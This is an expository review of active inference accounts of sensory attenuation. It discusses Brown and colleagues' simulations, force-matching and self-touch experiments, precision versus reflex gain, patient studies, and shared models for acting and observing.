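Brief attenuation explains how a movement starts better than it explains how a person holds a position. In the cup example, nothing pulls the hand back, so the hand and the belief both reach the target, no error remains, and the brain can safely restore the full weight of the senses. With the spring, an error of a tenth of the believed distance always remains. If $P$ returned to 100 while the spring was still pulling, the belief would fall to 0.09 and the arm would follow. Someone holding a heavy bag with a bent elbow would therefore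 need attenuation for as long as they held it, unless the brain learned to allow for the load in some other way.

### A simulated person pressing on their own hand

Brown and colleagues tested the argument in a computer simulation of someone who can press on their own hand and whose hand can also be pressed by something else. In the simulation, touch responds to the total force on the hand, while proprioception responds only to the force the person makes. The person therefore needs proprioception to tell whether they caused a touch or something else did.

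The simulated person's generative model contains two possible causes, one internal and one external. Each sets off a force that dies away over about 400 milliseconds. The two causes work the same way in the model, except that the internal force affects both senses and the external force affects only touch. The model contains nothing about reflexes. The simulated person expects certain sensations, and the reflexes supply the force that produces them.

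The more force the person believes they are making, the lower their sensory precision. The parameter $\gamma$ (gamma) sets how steeply it falls, so a high $\gamma$ means strong attenuation. To make the simulated person press, Brown and colleagues gave it a prior belief that the internal cause would rise briefly to 1 and fall again. They set the log precision of this belief to 6. Log precision is the natural logarithm of precision, so each extra unit multiplies the precision by about 2.7. A value of 6 means a precision of about 400.

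With $\gamma$ at 6, the simulated person pressed normally. As the belief in a self-made force grew, sensory precision dropped, and the reflexes produced the predicted force. The predictions for both senses stayed close to the real values. The only sign of attenuation was the simulated brain's greater uncertainty about the forces during the movement.

With $\gamma$ at 2, the simulated person hardly moved. The sensory errors outweighed the intention, and the brain inferred with high confidence that there was no movement. It therefore predicted almost no change in proprioception, so the reflexes had almost no change to produce.

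Brown and colleagues also repeated the simulation while lowering $\gamma$ in steps from 6 to −4. (Below zero, sensory precision rises during a movement instead of falling.) The force weakened gradually, with no sharp point at which movement failed. Their two descriptions of the result at $\gamma = 2$ don't quite agree. For the single simulation, they write that sensory precision was still higher than the precision of the intention and that action was "profoundly suppressed". For the series, they write that the two precisions balanced and that the movement reached about half its maximum size. Both descriptions support the claim that less attenuation means less movement, but it remains unclear how much attenuation a normal movement needs.

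They suggest that something similar happens to athletes who "choke" under pressure. In this theory, paying attention to a signal means raising its precision, so someone who concentrates on how a movement feels would restore the evidence that they aren't yet moving. There is some evidence that people perform a well-practised sequence of key presses worse when asked to attend to it. But they still press the keys, though badly, whereas the simulated person barely moves. Attention could also disrupt a practised sequence for other reasons, such as by making people separately control steps that normally run together.

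### Why the force feels weaker than it is

In the simulation, the brain's best estimate of a self-made force was about as large as its best estimate of an equal force from outside. The only difference was that the simulated person was less certain about the self-made one. To explain why the self-made force feels weaker, Brown and colleagues also had to assume that people report the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, roughly the least force they are confident they felt, rather than their best estimate.

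Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate is 10 units for both forces. The interval reaches down to 9 for the outside force, but attenuation has widened it to reach down to 6 for the self-made force. The person therefore reports 9 units for the outside force and 6 for the self-made one, although the two are equal. If people reported their best estimates, the difference would nearly disappear.

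The argument for this assumption is that intensity has a threshold. A person either notices a pressure or doesn't, and the more confident they are that it is above the threshold, the stronger they say it is. This would explain why people can hear their own sounds as quieter but not as lower in pitch, since pitch has no such threshold. Brown and colleagues also mention experiments in which background noise made a sound seem quieter, and others in which attention made a visual pattern seem higher in contrast. They acknowledge that few experiments had directly tested whether uncertainty makes a sensation feel weaker.

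Because precision falls for the whole sense during a movement, the model also implies that people should find it harder to detect another person's touch while they are moving. This prediction follows from attenuation itself, not from the choice of a 90% interval, so it tests the theory better than the felt strength of a self-generated force does.

The simulation then reproduced the force-matching illusion. In the human version, people feel a force, try to reproduce it by pressing on themselves, and usually press too hard. In Brown and colleagues' version, the simulated person pressed first, and the program then applied an outside force equal to the lower end of the person's 90% interval. For intentions from half to twice the normal size, the self-made force was always larger than the outside force that matched it.

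Brown and colleagues describe the match with human results as almost exact. But the direction of the illusion follows from how they set the outside force. Its size depends on $\gamma$ and on the choice of a 90% interval, and a narrower interval would have produced a smaller illusion. The simulation shows that attenuation can produce the illusion if people judge intensity this way, but it isn't independent evidence that they do.

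### An opposing force that isn't there

A brain that can't turn its senses down can still get the body moving by making the intention more precise. In the worked illustration, only the ratio of ascending precision to prior precision matters, so raising both to 100 gives the same result as leaving both at 1. The arm then covers about 82% of the distance, compared with 8% when only the ascending precision is 100.

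Brown and colleagues simulated this compensation by reducing sensory attenuation and raising the log precision of the higher-level beliefs by 4, which multiplies their precision by about 55. The simulated person could press again and judged the strength of its own presses accurately, so the force-matching illusion disappeared. The researchers compare this with schizophrenia, because people with schizophrenia tend to match forces more accurately than others do.

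But each time the simulated person pressed on its hand, it now wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing back. Under normal attenuation, the true outside force had always stayed within the simulated person's 90% interval.

The false inference arises because a reflex needs an error to keep working, so the force a person exerts is always a little less than the force they predict. Suppose the intention predicts a touch of 10 units and the hand feels 9. If the senses have low precision, the brain can ignore the missing unit. If the intention has low precision, the brain can lower its prediction to 9. When both are very precise, it can do neither, and the only other explanation in the model is an outside force of −1.

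This result depends on the model containing so few causes. Real people know that muscles tire and joints stiffen, so their brains might attribute the missing force to one of these instead. Brown and colleagues suggest that the false inference resembles the delusion that someone else controls one's movements. They are also tempted to link the opposing force to the hostile content of many delusions, but concede that this stretches the argument too far.

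The simulation also weakens the claim that sensory attenuation is necessary for movement, because the simulated person moved with very little of it. Movement requires the intention to outweigh the evidence against it. Attenuation is the one way to achieve this that also lets the brain judge correctly who caused a sensation.

The balance can also fail if the intention is too weak. Brown and colleagues speculate that this happens in Parkinson's disease, while sensory attenuation stays intact. However, Limanowski and colleagues cite later recordings in which patients off medication had lost some or all of that attenuation. They also describe a simulation in which an arm had to point at whichever of three targets was highlighted. When the researchers lowered the precision of its choice between plans, the arm didn't settle on any plan and stayed somewhere in the middle.

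### High precision or low?

Brown and colleagues hold that sensory precision must be low when a person moves. Other proponents seem to hold the opposite. In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) writes that the weight on proprioceptive error "must be set high" during a person's own actions. Shipp and colleagues also write that action occurs when errors at the edge of the nervous system have high precision. But in the same paper they write that the motor cortex has to be "shielded" from those errors, or it would infer that the intended movement wasn't happening.

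The contradiction mostly disappears once ascending precision and reflex gain are treated as separate quantities. Shipp and colleagues' statement about high precision concerns reflex gain in the spinal cord, while their statement about shielding concerns the errors that travel up to the brain. *A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) combines the two ideas. To move, the brain has to raise the precision of the errors that drive the muscles and lower the precision of the errors that would revise its beliefs about the body.

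In the worked illustration, the two changes reinforce each other. With $P$ at 100 and a reflex gain of 9, the arm covers 8% of the distance. Raising only the gain, to 99, increases this to about 50%, because a stronger reflex removes more of the error at its source and leaves less for the senses to signal.

If a single number has to serve as both reflex gain and ascending precision, however, the arm never gets past the halfway point. Calling that number $G$, the arm stops at

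$$s = \frac{G}{2G + 1}$$

With $G$ at 0.1, the intention survives, but the reflex is too weak to stretch the spring far, so the arm covers 8% of the distance. Raising $G$ to 100 makes the reflex strong, but sensory evidence then halves the belief, and the arm covers just under 50%.

The equations in the 2013 paper by Brown and colleagues, like the pair in the previous section, use one number for both the errors that move the muscles and the errors that revise beliefs. Their diagram of the brain puts the first kind in the spinal cord and the second in the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, and the signal that lowers precision acts only on the thalamus. They warn readers not to take the details of this anatomy too seriously, but the separation their argument needs appears only in the diagram.

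Their simulated person could still move, probably because its reflexes differ from those in the worked illustration. In their equations, the error sets how fast action changes, so action keeps building as long as any error remains. A lower weight slows the movement but doesn't necessarily make it stop short. In the illustration, the reflex pulls in proportion to the error, like a spring. The stretch reflex Feldman describes is closer to this spring-like reflex, since a limb under a heavier load settles in a different place. The more closely a model follows that kind of reflex, the more it needs two separate precisions.

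Friston and Frith set two precisions separately in a simulated songbird that uses one generative model both to recognise songs and to sing them. While the bird listened, the errors in what it heard had a log precision of 2, and the errors that could drive its vocal muscles had a log precision of −8, so its predictions produced no sound. Friston and Frith then raised the muscle value to 8, expecting the bird to sing, but it produced only a faint, high-pitched noise without the structure of a song. When they also lowered the log precision of hearing from 2 to 0, which cut its precision to about a seventh, the bird sang a song that another bird would have recognised.

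The songbird shows that a system can give its muscles a high gain while turning down a sense, but it doesn't test the argument about starting to move. The first song failed because the bird heard each sound slightly later than it predicted, and the errors kept disturbing its beliefs about where it was in the song. Its brain had no evidence from the vocal muscles that they were at rest, because Friston and Frith left out the proprioceptive errors that would travel up to it. The two precisions also belonged to different senses. In the harder case, a single proprioceptive error has to count for a lot in the spinal cord and for little in the brain.

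The bird could also have sung without attenuation if its model had included the delay, as the model for Perrinet and colleagues' simulated eye did. Friston and Frith chose attenuation as the simpler solution. They conclude that attenuation prevents people from speaking and listening at the same time. But they add that it is a matter of degree, so a speaker can still notice a slip of the tongue as long as the intention outweighs the sound of the voice.

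Shipp and colleagues propose a different mechanism for proprioception. The attenuation in Brown and colleagues' simulation comes and goes with each movement. In Shipp and colleagues' account, the motor cortex loses most of its input layer during development, so its protection from proprioceptive errors is largely permanent. The sensory cortex still receives the errors, uses them to work out where the body is and passes the result to the motor cortex. This would let a person correct a movement under way, but it would also let evidence of stillness reach the motor cortex indirectly, so some temporary attenuation may also be needed.

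The distinction does not resolve one disagreement. Clark believes that people feel in control of a movement when proprioceptive errors have a high weight and the brain's predictions account for them. Limanowski and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, that a weakened sensation from the body is a cue that the movement is one's own, and a strong one suggests that someone or something else caused it. Both claims concern what the brain infers from the body's signals, so assigning the high weight to the reflexes doesn't reconcile them.

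Even in recent work, "sensory precision" can mean either reflex gain or ascending precision. Limanowski and colleagues raised it in the simulated pointing arm to mimic damage that cuts the pathways normally keeping it low. The arm moved fairly normally, although Brown and colleagues' model would predict that it would freeze. But an unexpected tug on a tendon set off a greatly exaggerated reflex, much as it does in patients after a stroke. (Parr, Limanowski and colleagues likewise simulated a doctor's examination of the motor system in *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*.) The results most likely differ because the parameter acted mainly as reflex gain in the pointing arm and mainly as ascending precision in the simulated person pressing on their hand.

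## What measurements of sensory attenuation show

If the brain gives its bodily senses less weight in order to move, people should feel less while they are moving. Experiments show two such effects. A touch that people give themselves feels weaker than the same touch from outside, and a moving limb is less sensitive to any touch, which is known as gating. Brown and colleagues attributed both effects to a single fall in sensory precision. Most researchers who have measured self-touch explain it differently, and some of their experiments can distinguish between the explanations.

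### Three explanations

In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith proposed that self-touch feels weak because the brain cancels it. In their account, the brain uses the forward model of standard motor control theory to predict a self-made touch, then removes some or all of the predicted touch from the incoming signal. This makes touches from outside easier to notice. If this cancellation account is right, a movement should weaken only the sensations it causes, and only when they arrive at the predicted time and place.

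According to active inference, the brain instead lowers the precision of all signals from the body, whatever caused them. People should therefore be worse at telling one touch from another, and this effect should begin before they move.

The psychologists Clare Press and Daniel Yon defend a third explanation, sharpening. In vision, people detect things more readily when they expect them, perhaps because the brain amplifies signals that match its predictions. Press and Yon think touch works the same way, so an expected touch should feel stronger than an unexpected one. They attribute much of the weakness of self-touch to gating, a general suppression that they think doesn't depend on prediction.

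| Situation | Cancellation | Lowered precision | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand touches the other, which is at rest | Feels weaker | Feels weaker and is harder to judge | Feels stronger, unless gating hides the effect |
| Something unrelated touches a moving limb | No effect, so gating needs another cause | Feels weaker and is harder to judge | Feels weaker because of gating |
| A movement causes an expected touch rather than an unexpected one | Expected touch feels weaker | No difference | Expected touch feels stronger |

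### Tickling and force matching

The best-known example of attenuation is that people can't tickle themselves. In 1998 Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith scanned people's brains during self-touch and during the same touch from an external source. Self-touch produced less activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and in the cerebellum, as Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022) recount in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*. Many researchers locate forward models in the cerebellum.

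Blakemore and colleagues then put a robot between the moving hand and the touched skin, so that they could delay the touch or change its direction. According to *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*, the touch tickled more the further it departed from the movement that caused it. The cancellation account predicts this, because the forward model's prediction can remove little of a touch that comes later or in a different direction than predicted.

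Results from George Van Doorn and colleagues fit active inference better. They reported in 2014 that people still couldn't tickle themselves during a body-swap illusion, in which they seem to occupy someone else's body. In 2015 they reported that self-touch remained less ticklish even when the apparatus disturbed the path of the touch. If the brain reduces the weight of all touch during a movement, the path shouldn't matter. The conflict with Blakemore's robot results is hard to resolve from ticklishness ratings alone, because they are subjective and the two groups used different equipment.

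Force matching, the task that Brown and colleagues simulated, measures sensory attenuation numerically. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues introduced it in 2003, using a motorised lever that presses on the left index finger. In the direct version, people reproduce the force by pressing on the lever with their right index finger. In the indirect version, they use their right hand to move a joystick or slider that controls the motor. They press too hard in the direct version but are nearly accurate in the indirect one, even though they control the force in both.

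*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis. It combines new and published data from several laboratories, including one set of 121 people. Earlier studies had usually compared the force people produced with the force they had felt. That comparison mixes attenuation with memory errors, because people tend to remember each force as closer to the average of recent ones. The paper instead compares the direct and indirect versions of the task. Memory errors are the same in both, so the difference between them isolates attenuation.

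They tested two ways in which the brain might weaken a self-made force. It could subtract a fixed amount, or it could divide the force by some factor $K$. If it divides, a person who sets the slider to a force $F_I$ should press directly with a force of

$$F_D = K \times F_I$$

because the direct force has to be $K$ times larger to feel the same. Division fitted the data better in every group. In the set of 121 people, $K$ was about 1.61, so someone who set the slider to 2 newtons would press with about 3.2 newtons. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) Put the other way round, the self-made force felt 38% weaker. Division also explains why people can feel even the lightest touch of their own fingers, which subtracting a fixed amount might remove completely.

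The model makes a less obvious prediction. A forward model is noisy, so $K$ should vary from one attempt to the next, and direct presses should be more variable than slider settings. If $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_I$ are the standard deviations of $K$ and of the slider settings, and $K$ and $F_I$ now stand for averages, the variance of the direct force is

$$\sigma_D^2 = F_I^2\,\sigma_K^2 + (K^2 + \sigma_K^2)\,\sigma_I^2$$

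For the 121 people, $\sigma_K$ was about 0.15. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's slider settings average 2 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of their direct presses would be 0.48 newtons if $K$ were constant and 0.57 if it varied. Valè and colleagues found this kind of extra variability in every dataset with both versions of the task, even when they compared direct and indirect forces of the same average size.

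The extra variability supports their model but doesn't rule out active inference. Lower precision could also make people's judgements more variable, depending on how the brain lowers it, and Brown and colleagues made no prediction about this. Valè and colleagues' stronger objection is to the assumption that uncertain forces feel weaker, which the simulated illusion depended on. They call this assumption seemingly ad hoc and argue that it conflicts with other research on perception.

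### The conditions for attenuation

Later experiments mostly use a simpler task. A motor taps the left index finger twice, and the person says which tap felt stronger. One tap is always 2 newtons, and the other varies between 1 and 3. Researchers vary what the right hand does during the 2-newton tap and measure how much weaker that tap feels.

Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson (2020), in *Efference Copy Is Necessary for the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch*, tested whether a movement has to be voluntary to weaken the touch it causes. Thirty people either tapped a sensor above their left finger with their right finger, or rested the right finger on a support that suddenly dropped away, so that it fell on the sensor. Both kinds of contact triggered a tap on the left finger. Taps triggered by the voluntary movement felt about 0.2 newtons weaker than taps delivered while both hands were still.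 Taps triggered by the falling finger felt as strong as those with no movement. Recordings from a hand muscle confirmed that people stayed relaxed during the fall, and none of them reported imagining the movement.

The falling finger also landed with less force, averaging 0.43 newtons compared with 1.21 for an active tap. However, people whose fingers landed harder did not feel the tap as weaker, so the difference in force probably doesn't explain the result.

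Kilteni and colleagues conclude that attenuation requires an efference copy. Their experiment shows that attenuation occurs only when the brain produces the movement itself, and that predictable contact between two fingers isn't enough. But in active inference, a voluntary movement also involves a descending prediction of how the movement will feel, which is absent when the finger falls. The brain could use the same generative model to predict the touch and cancel it. Comparing active and passive movement can therefore distinguish cancellation from a general effect of expecting contact, but it can't show whether the cancellation depends on a copy of the motor command or on a descending prediction.

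Attenuation depends more on expecting contact than on making it. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, observed attenuation even when the fingers unexpectedly failed to meet. Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, repeated the test with 30 blindfolded people. On a fifth of the trials, a motor quietly removed the sensor they were about to tap, so the right finger touched nothing while the left finger still received its tap. That tap felt weaker than one received at rest, but the attenuation was about 35% smaller than when the fingers made contact. In two other experiments, where people knew their fingers would never meet, there was no attenuation.

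One of the paper's reviewers suggested that missing the sensor might simply have distracted people. Job and Kilteni replied that a surprising touch had felt stronger in their laboratory's earlier experiments, so surprise probably reduced the attenuation rather than causing it.

Attenuation also depends on timing. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024), in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*, tapped 29 people on the left finger at different moments while they reached towards it with their right hand. The reach took about half a second. Taps felt weaker the closer they were to the moment of contact. They felt weakest at contact and much stronger again 300 milliseconds later. When people made similar reaches without expecting to touch themselves, this gradual change disappeared.

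This timing fits poorly with the explanation that Brown and colleagues gave. If attenuation exists to let a movement begin, it should be strong at the start of the reach, when the evidence of stillness is strongest, but it was weak then and strong at the end. One possible reply is that the left hand wasn't the one that had to move, but in that case lowered precision doesn't explain why a touch on it would feel weaker at all.

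People can also learn to expect the touch at a new time. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, after participants repeatedly experienced a fixed delay between their movement and its touch, they began to attenuate the delayed touch and stopped attenuating an immediate one, which became more ticklish. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) found in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* that attenuation is also specific to location, even between neighbouring fingers.

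The weakness doesn't depend on how hard the moving finger presses, either. Sixteen people matched forces using equipment that halved, preserved or doubled the force between the hands. When Valè and colleagues reanalysed the data, $K$ was between 1.18 and 1.20 in all three conditions, even though the active finger's force varied fourfold. If effort or sensation in the active finger had suppressed touch in the other hand, pressing harder should have increased the attenuation.

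### Intensity and precision

A touch can feel weaker even when people can still detect small differences in its force just as well. Kilteni and Ehrsson used this distinction to separate attenuation from gating. They gave 24 people pairs of taps and measured both how strong the taps felt and how small a difference in force people could detect. The left arm either rested or slid forwards 25 cm, and either a machine or the person's own right hand triggered the tap on the left finger.

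Self-touch reduced the felt force on the resting arm by between 0.16 and 0.33 newtons, without making people worse at telling forces apart. Moving the left arm made people worse at telling forces apart, whoever had caused the tap, and reduced the felt force by only about 30% as much as self-touch did. When both happened at once, the effects added up. How much attenuation a person showed was unrelated to how much precision they lost.

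Kilteni and Ehrsson infer that active inference may explain gating but not the attenuation of self-touch. The theory requires that a moving arm provide less precise evidence, and it did. But the theory doesn't explain why self-touch felt weaker than an outside touch on the same moving arm, since movement should have reduced the precision of both equally.

The finding that self-touch leaves precision unchanged is less secure than it looks. In the experiment with the falling finger, people became slightly worse at telling forces apart whenever the right finger moved, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Job and Kilteni found no loss of precision for self-touch in their first experiment, but found one in their second and third. Dividing attention between two hands might be enough to cause the loss.

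Even so, the falling-finger result is evidence against the proposal that uncertainty makes a touch feel weaker. Precision seemed to fall by about the same amount in active and passive movement, but only active movement made the tap feel weaker. Gating shows a similar pattern on a larger scale, with a clear loss of precision but only a small loss of intensity. Uncertainty might help make self-touch feel weaker, but it can't account for most of the effect.

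Clare Palmer, Marco Davare and James Kilner (2016) applied mild electric shocks at the wrist during force matching and recorded the brain's response to each shock, which is normally smaller during movement than at rest. According to *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, they concluded that this reduction and the weaker feeling of a self-made force have different causes in the brain. The weaker feeling was associated with rapid brain rhythms that some researchers link to prediction error. People with more delusion-like beliefs showed less of this weakening, but such beliefs were unrelated to the reduction in the brain's response to the shocks.

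Palmer and colleagues still suggested that reduced precision might underlie both effects. Kilteni and Ehrsson object that the experiment did not measure how well people felt outside touches on a moving limb, so it couldn't compare the two kinds of perception. For active inference, the more useful finding is that brain responses can fall independently of felt intensity. The theory concerns how much bodily signals influence the brain's beliefs, and the brain's response to a shock at the wrist probably measures that more closely than a person's judgment of how hard they are pressing.

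### Attenuation before a movement

Only attenuation that starts before a movement could help the movement begin. People become less sensitive to touches shortly before they move, but a movement can also affect how they judge an earlier touch. Voss, Ingram and colleagues (2008), in *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals*, demonstrated this second effect by giving people a weak electric pulse on the right index finger just before a light told them which index finger to lift.

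In their first experiment, left and right were equally likely, so people couldn't prepare one movement in advance. A pulse that came 50 milliseconds before the light still felt much weaker if the person then lifted the right finger. It had to be 68% stronger than at rest to feel the same. Lifting the left finger made no difference. Nothing in the brain could have distinguished the two cases at the time of the pulse, so the movement must have altered the perception of the pulse afterwards. Since people took about 325 milliseconds to respond to the light, the movement masked a pulse that came about 375 milliseconds before it.

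In the second experiment, people were four times as likely to lift the right finger as the left. A pulse on the right finger felt weaker even on the rare trials when they lifted the left one. It had to be 52% stronger than at rest to feel equally strong. The right finger never moved on those trials, so no later movement of that finger could have masked the pulse. Preparing to move must have been enough to weaken the sensation. Only eight people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

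Preparation also appears to matter more than the command that reaches the muscles. Voss and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers delayed the output of the motor cortex. Attenuation occurred at the time the person had intended to move, before the delayed movement began. It must therefore originate before the final command, as active inference would predict. Standard theory can also explain the finding if the efference copy comes from an earlier stage of planning.

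Recordings from nerves and the brain avoid the problem of masking because they can measure responses before the movement starts. Kilteni and Ehrsson mention recordings from cats in which signals from a limb weakened on their way to the brain before the limb moved. In people, the brain's response to touch also falls before a voluntary movement but, according to Voss and colleagues, not before a passive one. This reduction is some of the best evidence for the change that active inference requires, because it comes at the right time, affects signals from outside as well as those the person causes, and occurs only when the brain is about to produce the movement.

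### Whether expected touches feel stronger

Thomas, Yon and colleagues (2021) argued in *Action enhances predicted touch* that earlier experiments had never tested prediction properly. Research on self-touch had mostly compared moving with staying still, which differ in many ways besides prediction, whereas research on vision compares likely events with unlikely ones.

Thomas and colleagues ran three experiments with 30 people each. In the first, people moved the right index finger downwards and received a tap on the left one. When the right finger hit a button, the tap felt weaker than on trials without movement, as usual. When it stopped in mid-air and a motion tracker triggered the tap, the tap felt stronger. They suggested that the sensation in the right finger had also caused the weakening in earlier studies.

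In the other two experiments, people learned that each of two movements caused a tap on a particular finger of the left hand. The tap then came to the expected finger on two thirds of the trials and to the other finger on the rest. Taps on the expected finger felt stronger in both experiments, by about a fifth of a step on a scale of seven forces. In one of the experiments, this difference only just reached statistical significance.

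Job and Kilteni showed that the result of Thomas and colleagues' first experiment came from the condition used for comparison. On the trials without movement, Thomas and colleagues had told people not to move, at random and without warning. Job and Kilteni repeated the procedure and added a block in which people rested. Touches felt the same after a mid-air movement as at rest, but weaker after an instruction not to move, which is why the movement had seemed to make them stronger. The missed-contact trials are also evidence against the idea that attenuation comes from sensation in the right finger, because that finger touched nothing on those trials.

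They didn't repeat the other two experiments. They reply that an arbitrary link between a mid-air movement and a tap of random strength is unlikely to make the tap feel self-made. They also point out that without a resting condition, no one can tell whether the expected taps felt stronger than usual or the unexpected ones weaker. Both points are reasonable, but the expected taps still felt stronger than the unexpected ones, and cancellation, if it applies there at all, predicts the opposite.

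People might also have been more inclined to answer "stronger" when the tap came where they expected it. Thomas and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of decision-making in which evidence builds up to a threshold. Expectation could change where the build-up starts, which would be a bias in answering, or how fast it proceeds, which would suggest a change in perception. They emphasise that adding the change in speed helped explain individual differences. But a change in the starting point alone improved the model's fit by 191 on their measure, and a change in speed alone by only 9, so much of the effect may lie in how people answered.

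A finding about touch during hand movement also counts against sharpening. *Why is a moving hand less sensitive to touch* (Bownds, 2022) quotes a study by Fuehrer and colleagues, who found that sensations on a moving hand are suppressed more when they match the feedback the brain predicts. Lowered precision for all bodily signals doesn't explain that difference either. Gating seems to be partly a general loss of sensitivity and partly a response to what the brain expects.

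The two camps may be studying different kinds of prediction. People have touched their own bodies since before birth, and Job and Kilteni suggest that the brain handles the familiar results of such actions differently from those it learned to expect an hour ago. Thomas and colleagues accept that predictions might weaken sensations under some conditions. Neither position extends easily to the other senses. *The auditory brain in action* describes a reliable fall in brain responses to sounds that people make themselves, but mixed results for perception. *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing* found no attenuation when people watched an object that moved with their own hand.

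### Patients

Some patients attenuate sensations less than other people do, which makes them a harder test of the theory. If movement requires attenuation, these patients should have trouble moving or compensate in some way.

Shergill and colleagues (2005) gave the force-matching task to 19 people with schizophrenia and 19 without. In the reanalysis by Valè and colleagues, $K$ was about 1.37 for the patients and 1.71 for the others, so the patients' own forces felt 27% weaker rather than 42%. The plausible differences in $K$ ranged from almost nothing to 0.65, which is unsurprising with such small groups. A poor forward model would explain the patients' result by leaving more of the touch uncancelled. Active inference can also explain it, but because the patients could press the lever, the theory requires that they were compensating with a more precise intention, as in the simulation by Brown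 and colleagues. Force matching doesn't measure the precision of an intention.

In a large sample of healthy adults, attenuation increased with age, with $K$ rising from 1.45 in the young to 1.97 in the old. This complicates the idea that damage to the cerebellum explains the reduced attenuation in schizophrenia, because the cerebellum declines with age, which might be expected to reduce attenuation too.

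In functional movement disorders, people have tremors, weakness or other symptoms that don't correspond to known damage in the nervous system. Isabel Pareés and colleagues reported in 2014 that such patients lack the usual sensory attenuation in force matching. This fits active inference, which can attribute the symptoms to too much attention to the limb, much as it explains why athletes choke under pressure. However, the abnormal movements could also come first and change how the patient attends to the limb.

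Parkinson's disease is the most promising case, because patients find it hard to start moving and medication helps. Besides the recordings from patients off medication that Limanowski and colleagues cite, there is a force-matching study by Noham Wolpe and colleagues (2018). It found that attenuation was weaker in patients with more severe motor symptoms and stronger in those on higher doses of dopamine medication. Active inference predicts both relationships. But dopamine affects movement in many ways, so if a drug restores both movement and attenuation, that doesn't show that one caused the other. *Sensory Attenuation in Sport and Rehabilitation* also notes that brain responses and felt intensity don't always change together.

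### Whether movement needs attenuation

Cancellation explains most of what happens when people touch themselves, and lowered precision better explains gating. The best support for sharpening comes from the experiments with expected and unexpected fingers. None of these results shows that attenuation is necessary for movement.

Several measurements show that sensory attenuation can occur without movement. It occurred in a finger that people had prepared to move but kept still, and after an instruction not to move. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* found that imagining a movement made the touch it would have caused feel weaker. Active inference allows for attenuation without movement, because a prediction can move the body only if the reflexes are also ready.

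Movement without attenuation would be a bigger problem for the theory. In one sample of 322 people, 315 showed attenuation in force matching. The other seven could still press the lever, though measurement error might explain their apparent lack of attenuation. Slow movements are a better example, because gating weakens as a limb slows down. Kilteni and Ehrsson note that people usually explore a texture at 5 to 12 cm per second, too slowly to cause significant gating. If a hand can move like this without losing much sensitivity, a large loss can't be necessary for every movement.

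That argument is incomplete because these experiments measured touch, while the theory mainly concerns proprioception. The brain could reduce the weight of signals about the hand's position and leave touch on the fingertips almost unchanged. Attenuation might also be necessary only for the first fraction of a second, before the hand reaches a steady speed.

Gating also occurs when someone else moves the limb, and most studies find it about as strong as in voluntary movement. In passive movement, the person has no intention to move that needs protecting from evidence that the limb is still, so some of the loss of sensitivity must have another cause. For example, the many signals from stretching muscles and skin could mask a light touch. Only the gating that occurs before a voluntary movement starts is a good candidate for the role that active inference gives to sensory attenuation.

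The theory's account of schizophrenia makes the theory harder to refute, because movement without attenuation contradicts it only if an experiment also shows that the intention was no more precise than usual. A more direct test would measure how accurately people sense the position of a limb just before they move it, and prevent that accuracy from falling. If active inference is right, the movement should become weaker or fail to start, unless the person compensates with a more precise intention. If attenuation only accompanies movement, the limb should move normally.

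## How another person's movement can be predicted without being made

Sensory attenuation may help a person start moving, but it doesn't help a spectator stay still. Someone who watches a friend reach for a cup predicts the feeling of a moving arm while their own arm is at rest. If the spectator's brain gave less weight to the evidence that their arm is at rest, as it supposedly does before a voluntary movement, the prediction would be more likely to persist, and the spectator would be more likely to reach too.

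### One model for two people

The friend's hand speeds up and the fingers open. The watcher's brain had predicted that the friend would sit still, so visual prediction errors revise its belief until it infers that the friend is reaching. The watcher would use the same generative model to reach, so this belief also produces proprioceptive predictions. If those predictions travelled down the spinal cord, the reflex arcs would fulfil them and the watcher's arm would copy the reach.

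With a single model for their own movements and everyone else's, people can use what they know about moving to understand what they see. Two separate models would avoid the problem but lose this advantage. Someone who has often reached for cups can tell early on where a friend's hand is going, and probably why. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* describes a single model with four levels: intentions, goals, limb movements and muscles. When a person acts, predictions run down from the intention to drink to the muscles of the arm. During observation, prediction errors revise the beliefs at each level until the model arrives at an intention that explains the movement.

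Psychologists had already developed James's ideo-motor theory into "common coding" theories, in which the same neural structures represent an action whether a person performs it or perceives it. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, points out that these theories have a gap, because if thinking of a movement's effects were enough to produce the movement, nobody could imagine or watch one without making it. Yet one leading version, the theory of event coding by Bernhard Hommel and colleagues, explicitly excludes the late stages of movement.

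In theories with motor commands, the brain can represent another person's movement without making it by not sending the command. Active inference has no separate motor command, so the brain instead reduces the weight it gives to the prediction errors. Wiese counts this as a reason to believe the theory, but it is a fairly weak one, since only theories without a separate command need something else to prevent the movement.

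### A simulated agent that writes and recognises writing

In 2011 Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that used the same generative model to write and to recognise writing. Friston and Parr describe the simulation in their review.

The writing starts with six states in the agent's model, each linked to a point in the space around the agent. The states compete according to Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe competing species, so that each state in turn becomes active and suppresses the others. While a state is active, the agent expects its finger to be attracted to the linked point. Adams and colleagues describe this as a prior belief that an invisible moving target, which exists only in the model, will draw the finger along.

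From this belief, the model predicts how the arm should look and how its joints should be turning. The joints aren't yet turning that way, which produces a proprioceptive error, and action removes the error by applying forces to the joints. As the six states become active in turn, the finger moves toward one point after another. When its path is plotted as if paper were sliding past underneath, it looks like a line of joined-up letters, mostly resembling "j" and "a".

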